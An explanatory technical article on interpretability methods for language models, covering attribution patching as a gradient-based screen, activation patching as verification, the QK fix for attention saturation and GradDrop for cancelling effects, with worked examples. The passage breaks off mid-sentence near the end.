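# Attribution patching as a screen, activation patching as the check: finding the important components of a language model on a limited budget

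## What are activation patching and attribution patching, and why run one before the other?

Activation patching and attribution patching are mechanistic interpretability methods for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a particular behaviour. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one internal value with the corresponding value from a different run of the model, lets the model finish, and measures how much the output changes. Attribution patching uses gradients to predict the result of that experiment for every part of the model at once, but its predictions are sometimes badly wrong.

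Activation patching is exact but slow, so researchers often use attribution patching to decide where to run it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes this as the usual practice in broad searches, where researchers apply fast approximations across the whole model and intervene directly on a short list of components.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For each token position, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it in turn.

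A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then applies a softmax to these scores to get attention weights. It then sums the values, weighted by the attention weights. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number, applies a non-linear function to it, and adds a vector scaled by the result to the residual stream.

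The full computation from tokens to logits is called a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers it produces on a given text are the model's activations. A backward pass works through the same computation in reverse to calculate gradients. The gradient for an activation is the rate at which a chosen output quantity would change if that activation changed slightly. Attribution patching uses these gradients, whereas training uses gradients with respect to the model's weights.

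Here, a component is any part of the model whose effect a researcher wants to measure, and a node is one component at one token position. Researchers can choose how finely to divide the model. In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper that remains the most thorough study of the procedure, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat an attention head's query, key, value and output as four separate components and each MLP neuron as one component. With this division, one attention head has forty nodes on a ten-token prompt.

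### The true effect of a node

Activation patching needs a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour under study, and a reference prompt, which supplies the replacement activations. In one pair from Kramár and colleagues, the clean prompt is the line "City: Barcelona" followed by "Country:", which the model should complete with "Spain". The reference prompt replaces Barcelona with Beijing, so the right completion is "China". Every place name is a single token, so the two prompts line up position by position.

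Because the two prompts are so similar, swapping activations between them isolates how the model handles the city. To complete the Barcelona prompt, the model also has to detect that the text is English, that it follows a fixed format and that a country's name comes next. All of this is the same for the Beijing prompt, so swapping the activations responsible for it changes little. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the other prompt names the Louvre, patching finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. If the other prompt is an Italian translation, patching finds the parts that deal with the language and may miss the recall of facts altogether.

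The researcher also needs an output metric, a single number for how strongly the model shows the behaviour. Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of the clean completion, which is near zero when the model is confident of "Spain" and grows as that confidence falls. Another common metric is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on such choices, although activation patching (also called causal tracing or interchange intervention) was by then a standard technique. The metric may not matter much when ranking nodes by gradients. Kramár and colleagues compared three metrics on one task and found that the results were not very sensitive to the choice.

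Measuring one node then goes as follows. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and save the activations. Run it on the Barcelona prompt and note the metric. Run it on the Barcelona prompt again, but when the computation reaches node n, overwrite its activation with the saved one and let all later layers recompute. The true effect of the node is the difference:

I(n) = metric on the clean prompt with n patched − metric on the clean prompt

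Suppose the model gives "Spain" a probability of 0.9, and patching one neuron lowers this to 0.6. The metric rises from 0.105 to 0.511, so the neuron's true effect is 0.406. A negative effect means the patch made "Spain" more likely, so the node had been reducing the probability of the right answer. Such nodes are also part of the mechanism, so the usual measure of importance is the absolute value of I(n). Nodes at positions before the city's name have an effect of exactly zero, because the two prompts are identical up to that point and this kind of transformer computes each position only from that position and earlier ones.

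Noising replaces a node's activation in a clean run with its activation from the reference prompt, which tests whether the node is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising inserts a node's clean activation into a run on the reference prompt, which tests whether the node is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric. If a behaviour needs both of two components, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either component is enough on its own, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other still produces it. Kramár and colleagues use noising, which is also the default in this report.

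### The estimate from gradients

Take the clean run and hold everything fixed except the activation of a single node. The metric is now a function f of that activation. Write a for the node's value on the clean prompt and a′ for its value on the reference prompt; either may be a single number, as for a neuron, or a vector, as for a query. The true effect is f(a′) − f(a), and a Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

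f(a′) − f(a) = (a′ − a) · ∇f(a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a) + higher-order terms

where ∇f(a) is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply f curves. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

estimated effect of n = (a′ − a) · ∇f(a)

The formula multiplies how far the patch would move the activation by the slope of the metric at the starting point. The estimation error, which is the true effect minus the estimated one, is whatever the formula leaves out.

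The formula works well in a toy model with two nodes, u and v. Let z = u + 2v be the logit difference between "Spain" and the only alternative. The metric, which is the negative log probability of "Spain", is then ln(1 + e^(−z)). On the clean prompt, u = 0.4 and v = 0.3, so z = 1 and the metric is 0.313. The slope of the metric with respect to z is −1/(1 + e), or −0.269. The gradient is therefore −0.269 for u and −0.538 for v, which has a coefficient of 2 in z. On the reference prompt, u = 0.1 and v = 0.2.

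| Node | Change under the patch | Gradient | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | −0.3 | −0.269 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| v | −0.1 | −0.538 | 0.054 | 0.058 |

Both estimates are too low, by about 10% and 7%, because the curve steepens as z decreases and the formula is linear. They are still in the right order, which is enough for a ranking. The estimates are this close only because the patches are small. If the reference value of u were −3.6, the estimate would be 1.08 and the true effect 2.74.

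A real model can behave like the table or like that last case, depending on which part one patches. Much of a transformer is addition and matrix multiplication, for which a straight line is exact. The non-linear steps are the softmax in the attention heads, the multiplication of values by attention weights, the neurons' activation functions, the normalisation of the residual stream before each layer, and the final softmax. *Attribution Patching*, the write-up by Nanda that introduced the method under this name, compared estimated and true effects in GPT-2 Small as it completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the right name. The estimates were close for the outputs of heads and for their queries, keys and values, but poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. Nanda's explanation is that the method suits patches that change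 a small fraction of the residual stream, and swapping the entire stream is the largest change one can make at a position.

### What each method costs

Activation patching takes one forward pass for every node and every prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, because each of its roughly 2.6 million neurons appears at every position. At one forward pass a second, patching them all for a single prompt pair would take about 85 years. To draw conclusions about a task rather than one sentence, researchers need to average over many prompt pairs, which multiplies the time by the number of pairs. One of the paper's test sets has 120.

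Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair to cover all nodes. The forward pass on the clean prompt gives the activation a for every node, and the forward pass on the reference prompt gives a′. The backward pass through the clean run gives every node's gradient, since backpropagation computes the gradient at each intermediate step. Each node then needs only a multiplication or a short dot product.

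Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the whole gradient estimate takes as much as four forward passes. In his example, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, and patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much compute as the gradient estimate. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch position by position only for the heads that mattered.

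Coarse components such as whole layers don't need a first pass with attribution patching. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so activation patching each layer at each position of an eight-token prompt takes only 384 forward passes. Attribution patching is also least accurate for components this large. It is more useful as a first pass for heads, neurons and long prompts, where activation patching everything would take many more forward passes.

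### From heuristic to prefilter

Nanda began the work as part of a team at Anthropic and later published it in a personal capacity, as an account of an incomplete project. Some later papers date the write-up to 2022 and others to 2023. Kramár and colleagues trace the same first-order expansion to papers from 2016 and 2017 on making neural networks smaller and faster, which used it to estimate which parts a network could do without. Nanda linked it to activation patching by using the difference in activations between two prompts, multiplied by a gradient, to predict the result of a specific causal experiment.

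He presented attribution patching as an exploratory technique for narrowing down hypotheses that more rigorous methods would then test. He said he was not arguing that it was perfectly reliable or strictly better than activation patching. His evidence came mainly from one task in one small model, where the estimates recovered the broad outline of a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out by hand. He proposed, among other uses, using activation patching to check the components with the largest estimates. He also argued that if the method is a heuristic for search, overlooking an important component is much worse than flagging an unimportant one, and this point shaped later work.

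Nanda is also an author of the 2024 paper by Kramár and colleagues, which turned his suggestion into a defined procedure. The team used attribution patching as a prefilter, called the step of checking its output verification, and measured success by the total computation needed to find and confirm the nodes with the largest true effects. They ran the estimate in the noising direction, whereas Nanda's original write-up used denoising. AtP\*, the corrected form of attribution patching that the paper proposes, ranked nodes notably worse under denoising on one task, and the team say they have no satisfactory explanation.

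### The screen and its verification

The procedure in full:

1. Choose the prompt pairs, the metric and the set of nodes.
2. Run the screen: two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, then the estimated effect of every node.
3. Sort the nodes by the absolute value of the estimate, largest first. With several prompt pairs, average the absolute values, so that a node whose effect is positive on one pair and negative on another does not drop out of sight.
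4. Work down the list with activation patching, replacing each estimate with the true effect.
5. Discard the false positives, the nodes that ranked high and turn out to have little effect.
6. Stop when the budget is gone, or when the list has yielded enough for the purpose at hand.

The saving in compute depends on the assumption that a few nodes in a language model account for most of any one behaviour. Case studies of particular behaviours have tended to support this. If a behaviour were spread evenly over a million neurons, there would be no short list, and verification would take nearly as much compute as the full sweep.

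Kramár and colleagues allow skipping step 4 in some applications where neither kind of mistake does much harm, but evidence from outside pure language models is a reason for caution. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studies *π*0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. It reports a correlation of 0.089 between estimated and true effects, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For one type of change to the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of all, while activation patching gave a negative one. The paper plots these effects by layer, and Nanda expected trouble with components as coarse as whole layers, so the result is weaker evidence about heads and neurons. Still, nobody could have detected the failure from the estimates alone, without running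 activation patching.

Under a fixed budget, using activation patching to check the components with the largest attribution patching estimates first is also hard to beat. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) calls this a strong baseline, even though it proposes a competing method.

The procedure doesn't determine where to stop in step 6. A long run of small true effects suggests that the important nodes have all been checked already, but only to the extent that attribution patching ranked the nodes in roughly the right order, and we don't know whether it did.

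Verification corrects the screen's estimates only for the nodes it measures. Suppose a researcher can run 1,000 measurements. A useless node at rank 400 is a false positive, and patching it takes one forward pass, which reveals its true effect and removes it from the list. A node at rank 40,000 with the third-largest true effect in the model is a false negative. The researcher never patches it, so its small estimate stands, and nothing in the verified list shows that it is missing. The only sure way to find such a node is to verify every node, which the screen was meant to avoid. Because verification removes the false positives it measures, Kramár and colleagues did not assess how common they were and focused on false negatives.

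Each false positive uses up a measurement, and enough of them near the top of the ranking will exhaust the budget before the researcher reaches some important nodes. Underestimating a component is still worse than overestimating one, because it can make the researcher miss an important component for good rather than just waste some forward passes. Attribution patching underestimates components in two situations that Kramár and colleagues found to be common: attention saturation, in which an attention weight is so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient almost vanishes, and cancellation, in which a component's positive and negative effects nearly sum to zero.

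## Why does the gradient miss attention queries and keys, and how is that corrected?

Queries and keys affect the rest of the model only through the attention softmax, which is nearly flat when one position already holds almost all of the attention. Attribution patching relies on the slope at the clean activation, so in that case it predicts that changing the query or key will do almost nothing, even if the real patch would move the attention to another position. AtP\* corrects this with what Kramár and colleagues call the QK fix, which recomputes the softmax for each patched query or key and uses gradients only for the steps after it.

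Values don't have this problem, because a head's output is linear in its values as long as the attention weights stay the same.

### The softmax with one key varied

Take one head and one query, and patch the key at a single position t. The query's score with that key, called the attention logit, moves from a_t to some new value, while its scores with all other keys stay as they were. The weight on position t is

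p_t = e^(a_t) / (e^(a_t) + S)

where S is the sum of e^(a_k) over the other positions k. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(a_t) gives

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a_t − ln S))) = σ(a_t − ln S)

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. So however many positions the head can attend to, the softmax becomes a sigmoid when only one key varies. To keep the numbers simple, let ln S be zero, so that a logit of 0 means that position t gets half the attention.

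The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), where p is the attention weight. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at both ends. At an attention logit of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If the patch lowers the logit to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.88, and the head almost stops reading from position t. The linear estimate of that change is the change in the logit times the slope, or −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, which is about 45 times too small.

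How bad the estimate is depends on where the patch starts and where it ends:

| Clean logit | Patched logit | True change in weight | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| −6 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| −2 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The first two rows are the dangerous cases. In the second, the head ignores position t on the clean prompt, but the reference key would draw most of its attention there. Moving from 6 to 9 is harmless because the attention weight is saturated before and after the patch, so the estimated and actual changes are both tiny. Moving from 0 to 6 gives an estimated increase of 1.5, which must be an overestimate because an attention weight can't rise by more than 1. This can create a false positive, which verification would catch.

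The last row is the first patch in reverse, and its estimate is nearly right. So the same two activations can give a useful or useless estimate, depending on which one the gradient is taken at. This may partly explain why Nanda, who took gradients on the reference prompt, found close estimates for queries and keys in GPT-2 Small. But taking gradients there won't always work, because a head can be just as saturated on the reference prompt as on the clean one.

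Patching a query changes its score with every key at once, so a single sigmoid no longer describes the result. If the score with key k changes by Δa_k, the linear estimate of the change in weight on position k is

p_k × (Δa_k − Σ_m p_m Δa_m)

The sum is the average change in score, weighted by the clean attention weights. When one position has nearly all of the weight, its score change almost equals this average, so the bracket is close to zero. At every other position, p_k is close to zero. The estimate is therefore tiny everywhere, even if the new query would attend to a different position. *Echo* (2026), a paper on associative recall without the usual store of keys and values, also derives formally that softmax saturation suppresses the gradient on the query.

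### Recomputing the softmax

The QK fix is a compromise between activation patching and attribution patching. It reruns the softmax and approximates the rest linearly. The linear approximation needs the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights, which attribution patching's backward pass can also supply.

For a query, let p_k be its clean attention weight on position k, g_k the gradient on that weight, and p′_k the weight after the patch. The corrected estimate is

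estimated effect of the query = Σ_k (p′_k − p_k) · g_k

The researcher has to compute the patched weights p′ by combining the query from the reference prompt with the keys from the clean prompt and applying the softmax again. The weights from the reference run won't work because the keys are different in that run too, whereas patching one query leaves the keys unchanged. Each query has its own row of attention weights, so one pass over a head covers all of its queries and takes about as much compute as that head's attention in a normal forward pass.

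A key takes more work because many queries use it. Patching the key at position t changes one score for the query at position t and one for each query after it, and each of those queries then redistributes its attention over all the positions it can see. Write p_ik for the weight that query i gives to position k, and p′_ik for the same weight when only key t has been replaced. The corrected estimate adds up the effects over all the queries:

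estimated effect of key t = Σ_(i ≥ t) Σ_k (p′_ik − p_ik) · g_ik

The toy model from the previous section shows how much this can help. Its metric was ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit difference, equal to 1 on the clean prompt. Suppose one head attends to the city's position with an attention logit of 6 and gives the rest of its attention to one other position. Full attention to the city adds 3 to z, and attention to the other position adds nothing. The slope of the metric at z = 1 is −0.269, so the gradient on the city's attention weight is 3 × −0.269 = −0.807. Patching the city's key then lowers the attention logit to −2.

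| Method | Change in weight | Effect on the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.020 (estimated) | 0.016 |
| With the QK fix | −0.878 (exact) | 0.709 |
| Activation patching | −0.878 (exact) | 1.50 |

Plain attribution patching gives an estimate 94 times too small, which could push an important key far down the ranking. With the QK fix, the estimate is still less than half the true effect because it treats a curved metric as linear, but the key would now rank near other nodes with large effects.

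### Computing the key estimates quickly

The obvious way to calculate the key formula is to patch each key in turn and recompute the attention weights of every query that uses it. A prompt of T tokens has T keys per head, up to T queries for each key and up to T weights for each query, so the work per head grows as T³. For a 1,024-token prompt, that is about 358 million attention weights per head, even after leaving out the later positions that a query cannot see. The prompt has only about 525,000 pairs of a query and a key it can see.

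Kramár and colleagues describe a method in their appendix that gets the same result in O(T²) operations, because patching one key changes only one attention score per query.

Consider a single query and drop its index. When the weight on position t changes from p_t to p′_t, the other positions have 1 − p′_t to share instead of 1 − p_t. Their scores haven't changed, so they keep the same proportions among themselves, and each is multiplied by the same factor:

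p′_k = p_k × (1 − p′_t) / (1 − p_t), for every k other than t

Subtracting p_k from both sides gives the change in each weight:

p′_k − p_k = −s · p_k, where s = (p′_t − p_t) / (1 − p_t)

The change at position t itself is p′_t − p_t, which equals s · (1 − p_t). One formula covers both cases:

p′ − p = s · (onehot(t) − p)

Here onehot(t) is the vector with a 1 at position t and zeros elsewhere. One number, s, therefore determines the whole new row of attention weights, and calculating s requires only the new weight p′_t.

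That weight follows from the log-odds. Before the patch, the odds p_t / (1 − p_t) are e^(a_t) / S. If the patch adds δ to the attention logit, it multiplies the numerator by e^δ and leaves S alone, so the log-odds rise by exactly δ:

p′_t = σ( ln(p_t / (1 − p_t)) + δ )

No new sum over positions is necessary. Multiplying the change in the weights by their gradients then gives this query's contribution to the estimate for key t:

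s · (g_t − Σ_k p_k g_k)

The sum in the bracket is the same whichever key one patches, so it needs calculating only once per query. After that, each pair of a query and a key takes a fixed number of operations. The procedure for one head is:

1. Save the queries, attention logits and attention weights from the clean run, the gradients on those weights from the backward pass, and the keys from the reference run.
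2. Combine the clean queries with the reference keys to get the patched attention logits, and subtract the clean ones to get δ for every pair.
3. For each query, calculate the weighted sum of its gradients, Σ_k p_k g_k.
4. For each pair, calculate p′_t from the log-odds, then s, then the contribution s · (g_t − Σ_k p_k g_k).
5. For each key, add up the contributions of all the queries that use it.

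This shortcut adds no approximation, but it can cause rounding errors where attention is saturated. In the toy example, 1 − p_t is only 0.0025, so s is −355. The bracket is −0.0020, and their product is 0.709, the same as before. If the attention logit were much higher, a computer would round p_t to 1, and the formula would divide by zero. The published algorithm avoids this by working with logarithms. For the position with the largest weight, it computes the log-odds directly from the scores, as a_t − ln S, rather than from the rounded weight.

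The query correction takes about as much compute as the attention computation in one forward pass, and the key correction takes no more than that. Since a forward pass also runs the MLPs, the full QK fix adds the equivalent of less than two forward passes per prompt pair to attribution patching, and it covers every query and key in the model.

### What happened on Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues tried the correction on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts with Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. They measured the true effects of the queries, keys, values and outputs of its attention heads, and plotted each node's true rank against its rank under attribution patching. Attribution patching produced many pronounced false negatives, especially among the queries and keys.

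For each query and key, the team also recorded the largest change that its patch caused in any attention weight. Many of the false negatives had large changes, as one would expect from saturation. This alone doesn't prove that saturation caused them, because a patch that moves a lot of attention also causes a large change in later layers, and the linear estimate could be wrong there instead.

The ranking with the QK fix is more direct evidence, because the fix changes only how the estimate treats the softmax. It removed many of the false negatives and accounted for most of the improvement from AtP\*. GradDrop, the other correction in AtP\*, accounted for the rest. So saturation was a major cause of the missed queries and keys in this case. But the plots cover only one prompt pair, with a particularly simple contrast, so they don't establish how common saturation is across tasks.

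The team also tested attention nodes on 120 prompt pairs in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Attribution patching again did well, especially with the QK fix. For attention nodes, they recommend attribution patching with only the QK fix over many prompt pairs, and the full AtP\* for a single pair. For neurons over many prompt pairs, they recommend plain attribution patching, since the QK fix changes only the estimates for queries and keys. All of their experiments used Pythia models, and they caution that other model families might behave differently.

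### What the correction leaves out

For a patch to one query or one key, the QK fix computes the change in the head's own output exactly, because the new attention weights are exact and the values they multiply haven't changed. It still uses a linear approximation for everything downstream, including the later attention layers, the MLPs, the normalisation steps and the final softmax over tokens. If most of the error comes from these later steps, as Zhang and Wang argue, correcting one softmax can remove only part of it.

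Neurons have flat regions too, because a typical activation function outputs values near zero over a wide range of negative inputs. Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by patching the neuron's output instead of its input. Activation patching gives the same result either way, but using the output means the gradient estimate doesn't depend on the slope of that neuron's activation function.

This doesn't work for edges, the direct connections from one component to another, because a change in an earlier component has to pass through a neuron's activation function to reach its output. The correction proposed in the appendix is similar to the QK fix. It estimates linearly how the earlier component changes the neuron's input, recomputes the activation function exactly, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient. When each neuron is a separate node, the extra computation is negligible.

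Another way to avoid the flat spot is to use the average slope between the clean and patched values. Between attention logits of 6 and −2, the average slope of the sigmoid is 0.11, and multiplying it by the logit change of −8 gives the true change of −0.88. *DeltaTrace* (2026), an attribution method for reasoning models, similarly uses the attention probabilities from both runs in its backward calculation through the softmax. However, it divides the whole difference between two runs among their inputs, with all the queries, keys and values changing together. Activation patching changes one node and keeps the others at their clean values, so a slope based on two complete runs may not match the effect of a single patch.

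A gradient on an attention score can also vanish for a reason that the QK fix does not address. The gradient on the score for position t is

p_t × Σ_(k ≠ t) p_k · (g_t − g_k)

Saturation makes a score's gradient small because p_t or all the other weights are close to zero. The gradient is also small when the positions that receive attention have similar gradients, because moving attention between them makes little difference. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. In the paper's example, a head has attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions with values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores moves the attention to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1 unless both scores are removed.

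In this example, the QK fix estimates zero effect for each score on its own, and activation patching would also give zero. The estimate is correct, but neither method shows that the two positions matter together. Edin and colleagues try to detect such cases by raising the softmax temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the attention weights more evenly and is meant to approximate changing several scores at once. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a later paper on attribution methods, uses a temperature of 2 for this step. A researcher who ranks nodes this way should not verify them by patching one node at a time, since that would reject the components that the higher temperature moved up the ranking.

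## How do opposing effects hide a component, and what does GradDrop do about it?

The QK fix deals with attention saturation but not with cancellation. When a node has two large effects of opposite sign, a modest error in one of them can remove most of the estimated total. GradDrop, the second correction in AtP\*, repeats the backward pass with a different layer's gradient removed each time, which reduces the cancellation in some of the repeats.

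### Direct and indirect effects

The model computes its logits from the final residual stream. Patching a node changes that stream in two ways. The node's changed output stays in the stream to the end, which produces the direct effect. Later layers also read the changed stream and write different outputs to it, which produces the indirect effect. The two add up to the true effect that activation patching measures.

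A researcher can isolate the direct effect by swapping the component's output in the residual stream just before the final normalisation, so that the swap doesn't change what any later layer computes. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses this method and subtracts the direct effect from the total effect to get the indirect effect.

Only nodes at the last token position can have a direct effect, because the model predicts the next token from that position alone. A neuron at the position of "Barcelona" can influence the answer only through later attention heads that carry its information forward.

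### How a small error hides a node

Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its true total effect is 1. If attribution patching estimates the direct effect exactly but makes the indirect effect 10% too large, at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1. The 10% error in one effect becomes a 90% error in the total, and the neuron ranks alongside nodes with a tenth of its importance.

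In general, a relative error of ε in the indirect part causes a relative error of ε × |indirect effect| / |true effect| in the total, which is 9ε here. The indirect part is also likely to have the larger errors, because it passes through the non-linear steps of later layers.

The error hides the neuron only if it is about the right size. If the indirect estimate were −8.1, the total would be 1.9 and the neuron would rank too high. If it were −11, the total would be −1, which has the correct absolute value by luck. The absolute estimate is 0.1 or less only when the indirect estimate is between 10% and 12.2% too large in magnitude. Because this range is narrow, Kramár and colleagues call these false negatives brittle, but a large model has billions of nodes whose errors could fall within it.

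An estimate near zero can be correct. If a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −10, for example because later layers compensate for the patch, its true effect is zero.

### The GradDrop procedure

For a model with L layers, GradDrop works as follows:

1. Run the two forward passes of ordinary attribution patching.
2. Pick a layer and run the backward pass with the gradient on that layer's contribution to the residual stream set to zero. Gradients can still flow past the layer along the stream itself.
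3. Multiply the new gradients by the activation differences to get a fresh estimate for every node.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, so that every node has L estimates.
5. Average the absolute values of these estimates and multiply by L/(L − 1).

Written as a formula, with Î_ℓ(n) for the estimate when layer ℓ is dropped:

GradDrop estimate of n = 1/(L − 1) × Σ_ℓ |Î_ℓ(n)|

Zeroing a layer's gradient is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value, so that it can't react to the patch. Suppose the neuron from the example is in a 12-layer model and a single later layer carries its whole indirect effect:

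| Layer dropped | Direct part | Indirect part | Absolute estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own layer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The later layer with the indirect effect | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Each of the other ten | 10 | −9.9 | 0.1 |

The absolute estimates sum to 11, and dividing by L − 1 = 11 gives 1.0, ten times the original estimate.

This equals the true effect only by coincidence. In an 80-layer model, the same neuron would get (10 + 78 × 0.1) / 79, or about 0.23, because the one informative repeat counts for less in the average. If the true effects had cancelled exactly, the neuron would have had no net effect, but the 12-layer result would still have been 0.91. GradDrop moves nodes with large opposing effects up the ranking, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate in general. Activation patching is then needed to determine which of those nodes matter.

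The factor L/(L − 1) corrects for the repeat that leaves out the node's own layer, which always gives zero. Without it, the estimate for a node with only a direct effect would be one twelfth smaller in this model.

GradDrop adds L backward passes to ordinary attribution patching, but no forward passes. A backward pass starts at the last layer, so dropping one layer leaves the gradients in all later layers unchanged. Reusing those gradients reduces the added compute to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 backward passes, or 6.5 instead of 12 for a 12-layer model. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, this equals 13 forward passes per prompt pair, compared with four for attribution patching alone. GradDrop is easy to combine with the QK fix because the changes in attention weights are the same in every repeat and only the gradients differ.

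### Three requirements, and how far the proof goes

Kramár and colleagues analyse GradDrop by splitting the gradient into paths. Each path from a node to the output goes through some of the later layers and bypasses the others along the residual stream. The direct effect travels along the path that bypasses all of them. Attribution patching adds up the estimates for all paths, and dropping a layer removes every path through it. Kramár and colleagues then set three requirements for the method.

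GradDrop should not make any estimate much smaller, since that would create new false negatives. If only K later layers matter for a node, dropping any of the L − K − 1 remaining layers, not counting the node's own, leaves its estimate unchanged. GradDrop's result is therefore at least (L − K − 1)/(L − 1) times the original estimate. With 12 layers and K = 1, a node can lose at most an eleventh of its estimate. This bound is proved, but it is useful only when K is small. For a first-layer neuron that influences the output through all eleven later layers, the bound is zero. The authors assume that K is small for most nodes, citing earlier work on residual networks.

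GradDrop also should not usually make estimates much larger, because the resulting false positives would use up the verification budget. The authors prove that a large increase requires a lot of cancellation. For a threefold increase with 12 layers and K = 1, the absolute values of all the path estimates must add up to at least 33 times the original estimate. They judge this much cancellation possible but generally unlikely in real models, though they don't prove that it is unlikely.

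GradDrop should also considerably raise the estimate for a node hidden by cancellation. This works if the absolute changes from dropping each layer add up to not much less than the whole estimated indirect effect. The sum can't be smaller than that effect when every indirect path goes through just one later layer, but it can be when paths go through several, which the authors call "possible but intuitively unlikely".

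GradDrop can still miss a neuron when two later layers can stand in for each other, because it never drops both at once. Suppose the direct effect is still +10, the paths through layer 7 alone and layer 9 alone each contribute −9.9, and the path through both contributes +9.9, because layer 9 has less to counteract once layer 7 has acted. The total is 0.1. Dropping layer 7 removes two of these paths and leaves 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. Dropping layer 9 also leaves 0.1, so GradDrop returns 0.1 and the neuron stays hidden.

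The authors ultimately rely on their experiments, in which GradDrop consistently either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

### Evidence from Pythia and Gemma

On the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, Kramár and colleagues compared the true ranks of Pythia-12B's neurons with the ranks estimated with and without GradDrop. GradDrop sharply raised the estimated ranks of the neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly.

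To check whether cancellation was the reason, the team divided the size of each node's direct effect by the size of its true effect. This direct-effect ratio can exceed 1 only if the indirect effect opposes the direct one, and it is 10 for the neuron in the invented example. The most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0.77 among nodes with a direct effect and 0 among all nodes, because most nodes have no direct connection to the output.

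The first two ratios fit the explanation well. At a ratio of 12.2, the indirect effect is 11 to 13 times as large as the true effect, depending on the signs, so an error of 8% or 9% in the indirect part could bring the estimate to zero. At 5.35, the error would have to be between 16% and 23%.

The third neuron has a ratio of 0, meaning it has no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain why GradDrop rescued it. The most likely explanation is that two indirect effects cancelled each other, for instance +10 through one later layer and −9 through another. GradDrop would help in that case too, because dropping either layer exposes the effect through the other. An appendix to the paper describes GradDrop as a way to account for multiple paths whose effects may cancel, which would include this case. But the direct-effect ratio can't confirm this explanation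 for the third neuron, or for any node before the last position. Testing it would require measuring the effects through individual later layers.

So the published evidence for the mechanism comes from only two neurons, on one prompt pair in one model. It doesn't show how often attribution patching ranks nodes with high ratios correctly.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no benefit from GradDrop in a more recent test on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B. They ranked the neurons in a layer by attribution patching or by AtP\* with GradDrop, patched the top neurons (256 for AtP\*), and kept the attribution patching estimates for the rest. They then divided the sum of the remaining absolute errors by the sum of the absolute true effects.

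| Task | Error, attribution patching ranking | Error, AtP\* ranking | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 1.292% | 1.286% | 2.61 vs 3.46 |
| Completing a fact | 1.725% | 1.721% | 1.29 vs 2.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% | 1.67 vs 2.62 |

This measure covers all 14,336 neurons in a layer, so recovering one or two missed neurons would hardly change it. The ordinary ranking also found nearly all of the ten largest effects in these experiments, so GradDrop had few large false negatives to correct. The result is a reason to doubt that GradDrop improves estimates in general, but it provides little evidence on whether GradDrop finds the rare, badly underestimated neurons it is meant to find.

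Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their main comparison because it works at a different granularity. They group it with corrections that consider only the non-linearity next to the patched component. That description fits the QK fix, but GradDrop changes how the gradient passes through every later layer.

### Cancellation across prompts

Effects can also cancel between prompt pairs, which is why the screen averages absolute values. GradDrop has nothing to do with this problem.

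Suppose a node has true effects of +3 and −2 on two prompt pairs, and attribution patching estimates them as +2.4 and −2.4. Both estimates are only 20% off, but their average is zero. The average of their absolute values is 2.4, which keeps the node near the top of the ranking.

Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio:

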